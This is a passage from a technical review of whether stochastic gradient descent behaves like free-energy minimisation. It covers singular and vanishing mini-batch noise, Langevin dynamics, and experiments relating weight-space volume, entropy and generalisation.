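The Langevin theorems rely on noise that pushes the weights in every direction. Mini-batch noise cannot do this when a network has more weights than training examples, and it disappears when the network fits every example perfectly. The stationary distribution may then have no density, in which case its entropy is minus infinity and free energy cannot describe it.

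### Directions without noise

The deviations ∇Lᵢ − ∇L of the N single-example gradients from their mean sum to zero, so they span at most N − 1 directions. D(w) is therefore singular in any network with more weights than examples, as Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* With a million weights and 50,000 examples, at least 950,001 directions have no noise at any w. In small networks, Chaudhari and Soatto measured ranks of D(w) far below N.

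If a stationary density ρₛ exists, free energy falls at the rate

T² ∫ ρ uᵀDu dw, with u = ∇log(ρ/ρₛ).

When D is singular, the rate at which free energy falls is zero at equilibrium and also when u points only in noiseless directions. Free energy can therefore stop falling before it reaches its minimum.

Suppose w₁ has noise of variance 1 and w₂ has none. The long-run behaviour then depends on the loss. For L = ½(w₁² + w₂²), the drift shrinks w₂ to zero. The stationary distribution is unique but has no density, because it combines a Gaussian in w₁ with a point mass at w₂ = 0. For L = ½w₁², w₂ keeps its starting value. Every distribution over w₂ is therefore stationary, and the long-run one depends entirely on how w₂ was initialised.

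SGD noise loses rank in linear regression with more weights than examples. The gradient on an example with input x and target y is (x·w − y)x, which is parallel to x, so no SGD step can change the part of w perpendicular to all the inputs. Isotropic noise would spread that part out without limit, as maximising entropy requires.

Barbieri and colleagues prove that the continuous model has at least one stationary distribution, even if D is singular, under conditions that include bounded noise and a dissipative loss. They do not prove that this distribution is unique, and there can be more than one.

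### When the drift spreads the noise

Noise in one direction can still produce a density over all the weights. Take L = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²) and suppose that every random push moves both weights by the same amount, so all four entries of D are 1. After a push, w₂ returns to zero 100 times as fast as w₁. Pushes of different ages therefore displace the weights in different directions, and their sum can reach any point in the plane. The stationary variances are T and T/100, as with isotropic noise, but the weights have a correlation of 0.2, which lowers the entropy by only 0.02.

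This requires the curvatures to differ. If they are 1 and 1.1, the entropy is 3.0 lower than with isotropic noise. If they are equal, both weights return at the same rate, so they never leave the diagonal and their joint distribution has no density.

*Large-time behavior in non-symmetric Fokker-Planck equations* (Achleitner, Arnold and Stürzer, 2015) gives the general condition under which a linear drift and constant noise have a unique stationary density and the distribution converges to it exponentially fast. For a quadratic loss with positive curvatures, the condition requires some noise along every eigenvector of the Hessian. Free energy can temporarily stop falling during this convergence. In the example above, it does so whenever ρ/ρₛ depends only on w₁ − w₂, and it starts falling again once the drift has changed the density.

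An overparametrised linear model violates the condition, because the directions perpendicular to all the inputs have neither noise nor curvature. In a nonlinear network, the noisy directions change with w, which may help the noise spread. But Barbieri and colleagues know of no proof of convergence for singular noise when the loss is not quadratic.

### Collapse at a perfect fit

At a perfect fit, every example's gradient is zero, so every mini-batch gradient is zero and SGD stops moving. Any distribution over perfect fits is therefore stationary, as Wojtowytsch (2021) notes in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type Part II*. One such distribution is a point mass, which has zero loss but an entropy of minus infinity, so its free energy is infinite. SGD can therefore end in a distribution that is the worst possible under the variational principle.

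Squared loss allows an exact fit, where every example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is never exactly zero at finite weights, so the noise shrinks as the predictions become more confident but does not vanish.

The earlier regression example becomes a perfect-fit problem if all its targets are zero. Half the inputs are 0 and half are √2, so the loss is still w²/2, but the gradient variance is now D = w². The standard deviation of the noise is thus proportional to |w|, and the continuous model is

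dw = −w dt + √(2T) w dW.

By Itô's lemma, the chain rule for such processes, the logarithm of |w| follows

d log|w| = −(1 + T) dt + √(2T) dW.

This is a random walk with a constant downward drift, so w tends to zero with probability 1 at every temperature. The only solution to the zero-flow equation from the earlier example is |w|^(−2−1/T), whose integral near zero is infinite.

Actual SGD behaves the same way at ordinary learning rates. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, half the steps leave w unchanged and half multiply it by 0.8. After 100 steps, |w| is typically about 1/70,000 of its starting value.

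During this collapse, the objective, expected loss minus T times entropy, eventually rises. If the runs start with a smooth density, their entropy eventually falls by about 1 + T per unit of time. Because the loss approaches zero, the objective then grows without limit, by about T(1 + T) per unit of time. The free-energy theorem predicts the opposite for isotropic noise.

A perfect fit also undermines results on escape from basins. Barbieri and colleagues prove that the weights leave any bounded region in a finite average time if the variance of the noise along at least one fixed direction stays above a positive constant throughout the region. This condition fails if the region contains a perfect fit.

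### Noise that shrinks with the loss

For squared loss, an example's gradient is its prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. The variance of the gradient is therefore at most proportional to the loss wherever the output gradients are bounded. Wojtowytsch isolates this effect by setting D to κL times the identity, where κ is a constant. This noise acts in every direction when the loss is positive and vanishes at a perfect fit.

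The candidate for a stationary density is then a power of the loss instead of an exponential:

ρ ∝ L^(−1−1/(κT)).

The candidate stationary density is infinite on the set of perfect fits, so it defines a probability distribution only if its integral is finite. Let k be the number of directions in which the loss rises from that set. If the loss rises quadratically, the integral near the set is finite only when k > 2 and κT > 2/(k − 2). Otherwise, every stationary distribution lies entirely on perfect fits. Wojtowytsch expects SGD to converge to a nearby perfect fit in that case, so its final position would depend on where it started. The worked example has k = 1, so its distribution collapses onto the perfect fits at every temperature.

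With 50,000 such directions, the threshold for κT is only 0.00004. But the density must also have a finite integral far from the origin, which for a million weights requires the loss to grow faster than the 40th power of |w|. The theorem also assumes that the set of perfect fits is bounded, which Wojtowytsch calls unrealistic for deep learning. Even when the density exists, point masses on perfect fits are still stationary distributions, and it is generally not known whether training approaches the density.

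As the noise falls to the threshold, the density concentrates on perfect fits and favours flat ones. Wojtowytsch's general formula weights each fit by the average of (νᵀHν)^(−k/2) over unit vectors ν, where H is the Hessian restricted to the k directions. Writing a Gaussian integral in polar coordinates shows that this average equals 1/√(det H), which is also the weight under weak isotropic noise. Wojtowytsch argues that the two weightings differ, but the reported difference comes from using an exponent of −1/2 instead of −1 for k = 2.

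In this model, noise that vanishes at a perfect fit can select flat solutions as the volume argument predicts, but only near the threshold. The noise is also isotropic at each w, unlike real mini-batch noise.

### One point along a rescaling symmetry

Entropy favours spreading along directions that leave the loss unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues show that mini-batch noise can instead reduce that spread when the loss has a rescaling symmetry.

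Take the earlier network with output uvx. Let g be the mini-batch gradient with respect to the product uv. One SGD step changes u by −ηvg and v by −ηug, so

u² − v² becomes (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²).

The first-order terms cancel for every mini-batch, so noise cannot push u² − v² away from zero. Each step shrinks the difference as long as η|g| is below 1. If the single-example gradient with respect to uv has mean zero and variance 1, the difference halves about every 700 steps at η = 0.1 and B = 10. Weight decay of strength 0.005 would shrink it at the same rate.

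SGD therefore settles where |u| = |v|. On the curve uv = 1, this is where the minimum is flattest. SGD reaches a flat minimum here, but by contracting the distribution to a point along the valley. Independent Gaussian noise in u and v makes u² − v² spread without limit. In the simulation by Ziyin and colleagues, SGD had settled after 500 steps, while gradient descent with added Gaussian noise was still spreading along the valley.

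The condition |u| = |v| confines the weights to a set of zero volume, so the KL divergence between SGD's stationary distribution and any Gibbs density is infinite. For larger layers, SGD balances the noise so that the total gradient variance is the same in both layers. Ziyin and colleagues observed this in a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons trained on noisy targets, where the sizes of the two layers' weights also became roughly equal.

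This selection needs noise that persists. At a perfect fit g is zero, so u² − v² stops changing before it reaches zero. Strong noise can also drive the weights to u = v = 0, where every example's gradient is zero although the network has learned nothing. In the continuous model, this collapse happens if η/B exceeds the mean of xy divided by the variance of xy. For y = x plus independent noise of variance 1, with x a standard Gaussian, this threshold is 1/3.

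### Label noise

Random errors in the training targets can keep the noise from vanishing at the best solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without these errors. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices, and here it learns to reproduce a target matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, each singular value s of the target matrix corresponds to a single quantity a in the network, and training should bring a to s.

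Without label noise, the variance of the updates to a is proportional to (a − s)² near s. It vanishes as a approaches s, and the stationary distribution is a point mass, as it would be for noiseless gradient descent. With label noise of variance σ² and K layers, the stationary distribution is approximately a Gaussian with variance

T K σ² s^(2−2/K).

For four layers, s = 1, σ² = 0.1 and T = 0.005, this is 0.002, a standard deviation of about 0.045.

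Corlouer and colleagues call this approximately a Boltzmann (or Gibbs) distribution, but it is not the Gibbs distribution for the training loss. The loss has the same curvature in every a, so weak isotropic noise in the weights would give every a the same variance. With SGD noise and four layers, the variance for s = 1 is eight times that for s = 0.25.

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, equally balanced layers, and weights aligned with the target's singular vectors. In experiments that did not enforce the last two conditions, the final distribution of the largest singular value was sharply concentrated without label noise, but spread out and approximately Gaussian with it. Corlouer and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the distribution eventually shrinks to a point even with label noise.

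The theory also assumes fresh data at every step, so the network cannot memorise wrong labels. A large network trained on a fixed dataset can memorise them, and the mini-batch noise then vanishes because the fit is perfect. In large networks, the measured effective temperature falls during training.

### Adding isotropic noise

The standard mathematical repair is to add Gaussian noise to every update:

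wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηg(wₖ) + √(2ητ) ξₖ.

Here ξₖ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and τ > 0 is a temperature that the user chooses. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In the continuous model, TD + τI replaces TD, where I is the identity matrix, so every direction has noise even at a perfect fit.

With such noise, Barbieri and colleagues show that the stationary distribution is unique and that the process converges to it exponentially, under conditions like those of their existence theorem. The constant in their convergence bound goes to infinity as the added noise tends to zero. Taking this limit still shows that the continuous model of ordinary SGD has a stationary distribution, but not that it has only one.

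The stationary distribution of SGLD is approximately the Gibbs distribution at temperature τ if the mini-batch part TD is negligible, for example because η is very small. The strength of the entropy term then depends on τ, not on η/(2B). The user has added this entropy term, so it is no longer a by-product of SGD.

Weak added noise can also change the long-run outcome. In the overparametrised linear model, SGD alone never moves the part of w perpendicular to the inputs. With added noise of strength τ = 0.000001, the variance of w in each such direction grows by 2τ per unit of time and reaches 1 after five million steps at η = 0.1. In the network with output uvx, added noise counteracts the noise balance, which would otherwise shrink u² − v² to zero. If τ is 1% of T times the gradient variance, u² − v² has a standard deviation of about 0.2 near uv = 1.

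### Entropy over neurons

A different version of the principle applies to very wide networks. In the mean-field limit, the output of a two-layer network is an average over infinitely many neurons, and ρ describes how the neurons' weights θ are distributed within one network. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study noisy SGD with weight decay in this limit. Training minimises

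½ (mean squared error) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ dθ − τ S(ρ),

where λ is the strength of weight decay and τ the temperature of the added noise. This avoids the problem that a single trained network has no useful entropy, because one wide network contains a whole distribution of neurons.

The output is linear in ρ, so the squared error is convex in ρ. The entropy term makes the whole objective strictly convex, and it has a unique minimiser ρ*. This satisfies

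ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−Ψ(θ; ρ*)/τ),

where Ψ is the effective loss for one neuron, given all the others. It is a Gibbs distribution that appears on both sides of its own equation, because each neuron's loss depends on what the rest of the network does. A 2018 theorem by Mei and colleagues, on which Liang and colleagues rely, proves convergence to ρ* for smooth, bounded neurons and λ > 0.

Liang and colleagues approximate ReLU neurons by such neurons and study what happens to ρ* as the temperature tends to zero. They prove that the neurons' input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. An infinitely wide network therefore acts like one of finite width, which they call effective width collapse. The bound is seven directions for three inputs in a plane that do not lie on one line (P = 4), and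 999,001 for 1,000 inputs in general position in a plane. They acknowledge that such a bound is too weak to guarantee generalisation.

The theorem assumes that the distributions converge along some sequence of falling temperatures. At any positive temperature, ρ* has a density, so the neurons still point in every direction. The collapse appears only as the entropy term disappears from the objective, so it is not an example of entropy favouring a larger volume, although entropy may still help decide between distributions with equal loss.

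Liang and colleagues also show that the input weights of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons align along a few directions during SGD with weight decay. This is consistent with the theorem but does not establish that the theorem's mechanism causes the alignment, since small initial weights alone lead to alignment in other work they cite.

They describe the zero-temperature limit as recovering standard SGD, but the theorem takes that limit last. It first lets the width grow and the step size shrink, then lets the training time grow, and only then lowers the temperature. Mini-batch noise disappears in the first of these limits, so the entropy term comes entirely from the added Gaussian noise. If the added noise is zero from the start, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence or a unique stationary distribution. Liang and colleagues report that for noiseless training and several other kinds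 of noise, either convergence remains unproved or the stationary distribution has not been described explicitly enough. Wojtowytsch notes that the optimal-transport argument that turns isotropic noise into an entropy term does not easily extend to noise that shrinks with the loss.

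## Experiments on loss, entropy and generalisation

The theorems don't establish whether free energy describes SGD in practice, and few experiments have tried to measure it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues came closest by estimating both the loss and the entropy of networks trained at different learning rates. Other researchers have studied generalisation, either by removing mini-batch noise from training or by measuring how much of weight space good solutions occupy.

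### Loss and entropy at different learning rates

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. The smaller network had 8 channels and could not fit the whole training set, while the larger one had 64 channels and could. In both, the loss depended only on the direction of the weights, and a projection after every step kept the weights on the unit sphere. They tested 28 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 1, and each run lasted 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 passes through the data.

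To estimate entropy, they took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of one run and linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours. If K is the total length of the links, d the number of weights and N the number of samples, the estimate is

S = d log K − (d − 1) log N,

up to a constant that does not affect comparisons between runs. Let U be the average training loss. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower U − TS than the runs at all other learning rates. When the learning rates are closely spaced, this temperature is the slope dU/dS. The free-energy hypothesis passes the test if such a temperature exists at every learning rate and rises with it.

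In the small network, loss and entropy levelled off at all but the lowest learning rates. Both were higher at higher learning rates, until they reached the values for random points on the sphere. The fitted temperature rose steadily across the 18 learning rates between 0.00018 and 0.01. The large network behaved similarly, but only across 11 learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052.

At lower learning rates, the large network's loss and entropy kept falling throughout training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore divided the change in loss by the change in entropy between successive points in the same run. This ratio decayed towards zero, so they concluded that SGD at low learning rates minimises the loss alone. They found the same pattern with ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100.

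The proposed explanation is that mini-batch noise vanishes when the network fits the training data perfectly. Near a perfect fit, the typical gradient on a single example should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. On the full training set, however, it shrank only as the full gradient to the power 0.78. The exponent was closer to 1 on smaller training sets, so even the 64-channel network may not have been large enough for the noise to vanish on the full set.

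### What the fitted temperature can show

The test compares each run only with SGD runs at other learning rates, whereas the variational principle compares a distribution with every other distribution. In a plot of loss against entropy, a run has the lowest U − TS if all the other runs lie on or above a line of slope T through its point. The runs therefore pass the test whenever loss rises more and more steeply with entropy.

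Many distributions other than the Gibbs distribution produce such a curve. For a quadratic loss with any constant, full-rank D, the excess loss is (T/2) tr D and the entropy is (d/2) log T plus a constant. The slope is

dU/dS = T tr D / d,

which rises with the learning rate whatever the shape of the noise. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 100, Hessian-shaped noise passes the test with a fitted temperature of 50.5T, although its entropy is well below the maximum for its expected loss. Even a uniform distribution over a ball passes if the radius grows with the learning rate.

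A better test of whether SGD maximises entropy would compare it with Langevin training at the same average loss. If Langevin training had the higher entropy, SGD could not be maximising entropy at that loss. Comparing the fitted temperature with the measured noise would also be inconclusive, because in this example the fitted temperature always equals T times the average gradient variance, which is also the temperature for isotropic noise of the same total strength.

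The falling temperature in the large network is also weak evidence for the theory. Suppose a Gaussian cloud of weights shrinks towards the minimum of a quadratic basin with equal curvature in every direction. Its temperature, dU/dS, is 2U/d, which tends to zero with the loss even under noiseless gradient descent. The result shows that the large network had not reached a stationary distribution at low learning rates, but this adds little to the observation that the network's loss kept falling.

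### Estimating entropy from 1,000 samples

A thousand samples are very few for a distribution over tens of thousands of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in their later study of an ideal-gas analogy, cite a bias of order N^(−2/d) for a related nearest-neighbour estimator. For N = 1,000 and the 43,692 weights of their network, this factor is 0.9997, so the samples barely reduce the bias. Halving it would take about 10⁶⁵⁷⁶ times as many samples.

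Comparing entropies between runs assumes that the estimator's bias is roughly the same in every run, so that it cancels from the differences. This is plausible if a higher learning rate only scales up the distribution of weights, but not if it also changes the distribution's shape. When variance is spread over many directions, independent samples are all nearly the same distance apart, about √(2 tr Σ), where Σ is their covariance. In d dimensions, the estimate then behaves like (d/2) log tr Σ, whereas the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the determinant of Σ.

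For example, if the variance quadruples in half the directions and falls to a quarter in the other half, the true entropy stays the same. But the estimate rises by about 0.38 per weight, or roughly 16,500 for a network of this size. The estimator could therefore miss the differences in shape that distinguish isotropic from Hessian-shaped noise.

Samples from one stretch of a single run show how far the weights moved during that stretch. If the run stays in one basin, the samples contain no information about how probability is divided between basins, and the regularisation argument relies on that division.

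### The ideal-gas analogy

The ideal-gas study adds weight decay, so the length of the weight vector w can change. Weight decay γ corresponds to pressure p, and half the squared length, |w|²/2, corresponds to volume V. The temperature T is half the learning rate times the gradient variance at unit length, divided by |w|². With isotropic noise, the stationary length satisfies the ideal gas law pV = (d − 1)T/2.

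Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived four predictions:

- The length of the weights is proportional to (η/γ)^(1/4) when the gradient variance is constant.
- Each stationary distribution minimises U − TS + pV, which physicists call the Gibbs energy, when compared with runs at other settings.
- Entropy satisfies a Maxwell relation, which here means that ∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log γ = (d − 1)/2.
- Certain joint changes in η and γ alter the distribution but leave its entropy the same, as in an adiabatic process.

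A three-dimensional simulation with isotropic noise agreed closely with all four predictions. For real networks, the implicit potential Φ replaces the loss and has no known formula, so only the length and the Maxwell relation could be checked directly.

A narrow ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of η and γ. The length of the weight vector followed the prediction closely except when η and γ were both large, where the continuous-time model is inaccurate. After the noisy entropy estimates were smoothed, the Maxwell relation held to within about 3%. The thermodynamic analogy assumes that the gradient variance is constant, but it varied. At γ = 0.1, this made the effective temperature fall as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.32.

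The agreement with the Maxwell relation follows from scale invariance alone. Suppose we double every weight, multiply η by 4 and divide γ by 4. The gradient halves, so each SGD step doubles, and the new run is the old one scaled up by 2. Its entropy is higher by (d − 1) log 2, and the Maxwell relation is the same statement for small changes. This argument holds for any noise and any step size, and it does not assume that SGD minimises free energy.

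The relation cannot validate the entropy estimates either. Doubling every distance between samples raises a nearest-neighbour estimate by almost exactly the amount the relation requires, however biased the estimate is. The test of length is more informative because it checks the balance between gradient steps and weight decay. That balance depends on the total variance of the gradient, not on whether the noise is isotropic.

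### Training without mini-batch noise

None of these measurements concern test accuracy. The classic evidence that SGD noise improves generalisation came from comparing batch sizes. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews the history of these comparisons. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation. In 2017, Hoffer and colleagues found that better settings, including more update steps, could reduce the harm from moderately large batches.

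Later results were mixed. Shallue et al. found in 2019 that large batches often worked if the learning rate and momentum were tuned for them. In 2020, however, Smith, Elsen and De still saw a significant gap after searching for the best learning rate, and You et al. could not make full-batch training match SGD.

Geiping and colleagues then closed the gap for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images and changed the training procedure in stages:

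| Training procedure | Update steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled learning rate added | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

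Longer training and clipping closed about nine-tenths of the gap between full-batch training and SGD, so most of the gap was due to poor optimisation rather than a missing preference for wide basins. The remaining improvement came mainly from the gradient penalty of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, which does not involve entropy. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has a similar effect.

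These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten fixed versions of each image in advance. Full-batch training on the enlarged dataset reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Without any crops or flips, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

The original full-batch procedure reached 75.42% accuracy. When simple artificial noise was added, at the strengths tested, accuracy fell to 61.41% with additive noise and rose to 79.25% with multiplicative noise. Additive noise is closer to the isotropic noise of the Gibbs argument, but a single strength is a limited test of its effect.

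This study shows that image classifiers can generalise just as well without SGD noise. The noise may still affect ordinary training, because another mechanism can substitute for it when the noise is removed. The learning rate also decreased during training, so the experiments provide no information about a stationary distribution at a fixed temperature.

In an earlier comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple image classifier and a linear network using SGD, gradient descent with isotropic Langevin noise, and gradient descent without noise. SGD found the widest minima, and among solutions with the same training error, those in wider basins had lower test error. If entropy under isotropic noise were the cause, Langevin training should have found minima at least as wide. The result fits better with the earlier finding that SGD noise drives weights out of sharp basins.

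### Random networks that fit the data

If SGD maximised entropy among networks that fit the training data perfectly, it would sample uniformly from the volume they occupy. Its average test accuracy would then equal that of random networks that fit the data perfectly. Researchers can measure the accuracy of these random networks by "guess and check", which means drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the perfect fits.

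In a 2023 study, Chiang and colleagues argued that networks found by guess and check generalise about as well as those trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similarity to how Chiang and colleagues initialised SGD. The initial weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, and training almost stopped.

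Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. With the original initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and random sampling (guess and check) averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of random sampling hardly changed. Widening the network also helped SGD but not random sampling. SGD was therefore far from sampling uniformly among perfect fits in these experiments.

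Guess and check becomes too expensive beyond a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went further by restricting each weight to +1 or −1 and using the Wang–Landau algorithm. This algorithm takes a random walk through weight space that discourages returns to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. The record of visits then gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination. For their basic network on MNIST, which had about 76,000 weights, the test accuracies were:

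| Training examples | Random perfect fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient-based training shrank as the dataset grew, as it did in most of the other comparisons, which covered a deeper network, a wider one and a second dataset. Pakman and colleagues suggest that volume matters more with more training data, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with studies that favour the volume hypothesis.

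Their experiment also separates the effect of gradient descent from that of mini-batch noise. Full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. In those 16 cases, the mini-batch result lay between the full-batch and random results. Mini-batch noise may have pulled training towards typical solutions, as an entropy term would, but if so it made generalisation worse. Both methods used Adam and binary weights, so these results may not hold for ordinary SGD.

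Theory gives some support to the volume hypothesis without involving SGD. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a ReLU network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples and have weights in a bounded range. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the error rate on new data is at most of order

wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. The reason is that a large network can reproduce the small one in a great many ways, which together occupy much more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

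With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the large network has about 9 million weights, but wdWD is only 300,000, so the bound becomes useful at several hundred thousand examples if the hidden constants are near 1. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about Wε, so here it is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

The effect of network size depends on the model. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check generalises better with greater depth in matrix factorisation, but not with greater width. Peleg and Hein found that extra depth hurt both SGD and random sampling, while Pakman and colleagues found that random networks that fit the training data perfectly improved with width.

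### Entropy measured against test accuracy

Other studies measure how entropy varies with test accuracy at a given training loss. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with that loss and accuracy, so they measure volume, not SGD noise. An early example, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that the maximum-entropy state of a small network had much higher test accuracy than the states reached by typical training.

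*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four learning tasks, using methods from molecular simulation. They bounded the weights to keep the volume finite. At low training loss, the states with the most volume generally matched or outperformed networks trained with SGD. The 2026 journal version reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappears in one of the examples when the network is wide enough.

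These results support the idea that large volume and good generalisation go together, but they count against the claim that SGD maximises entropy. If SGD already reached the maximum-entropy state for its training loss, sampling that state directly could not generalise better. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, that SGD generalises better than random sampling, which is just as hard to reconcile with the claim.

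*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes grokking partly to a failure to reach equilibrium. It compares the long delay before generalisation to the slow relaxation of a glass that has cooled too fast. On this account, gradient-based optimisers trap the weights in solutions that fit the training data but do not generalise, although solutions with higher entropy exist.

High entropy may also make networks more robust to later training. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic then memorised new, noisy data. Those sampled for high entropy kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. The high-entropy networks came from a special sampling method, so the comparison suggests that ordinary training does not provide this benefit.

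Scherlis and Belrose estimated smaller volumes for overfitted networks and for badly generalising networks trained on deliberately poisoned data, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Volume also fell during training. They propose measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, because the probability of starting in that set is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Comparing this probability with the volume of the final region would directly test whether SGD favours solutions in proportion to their volume.
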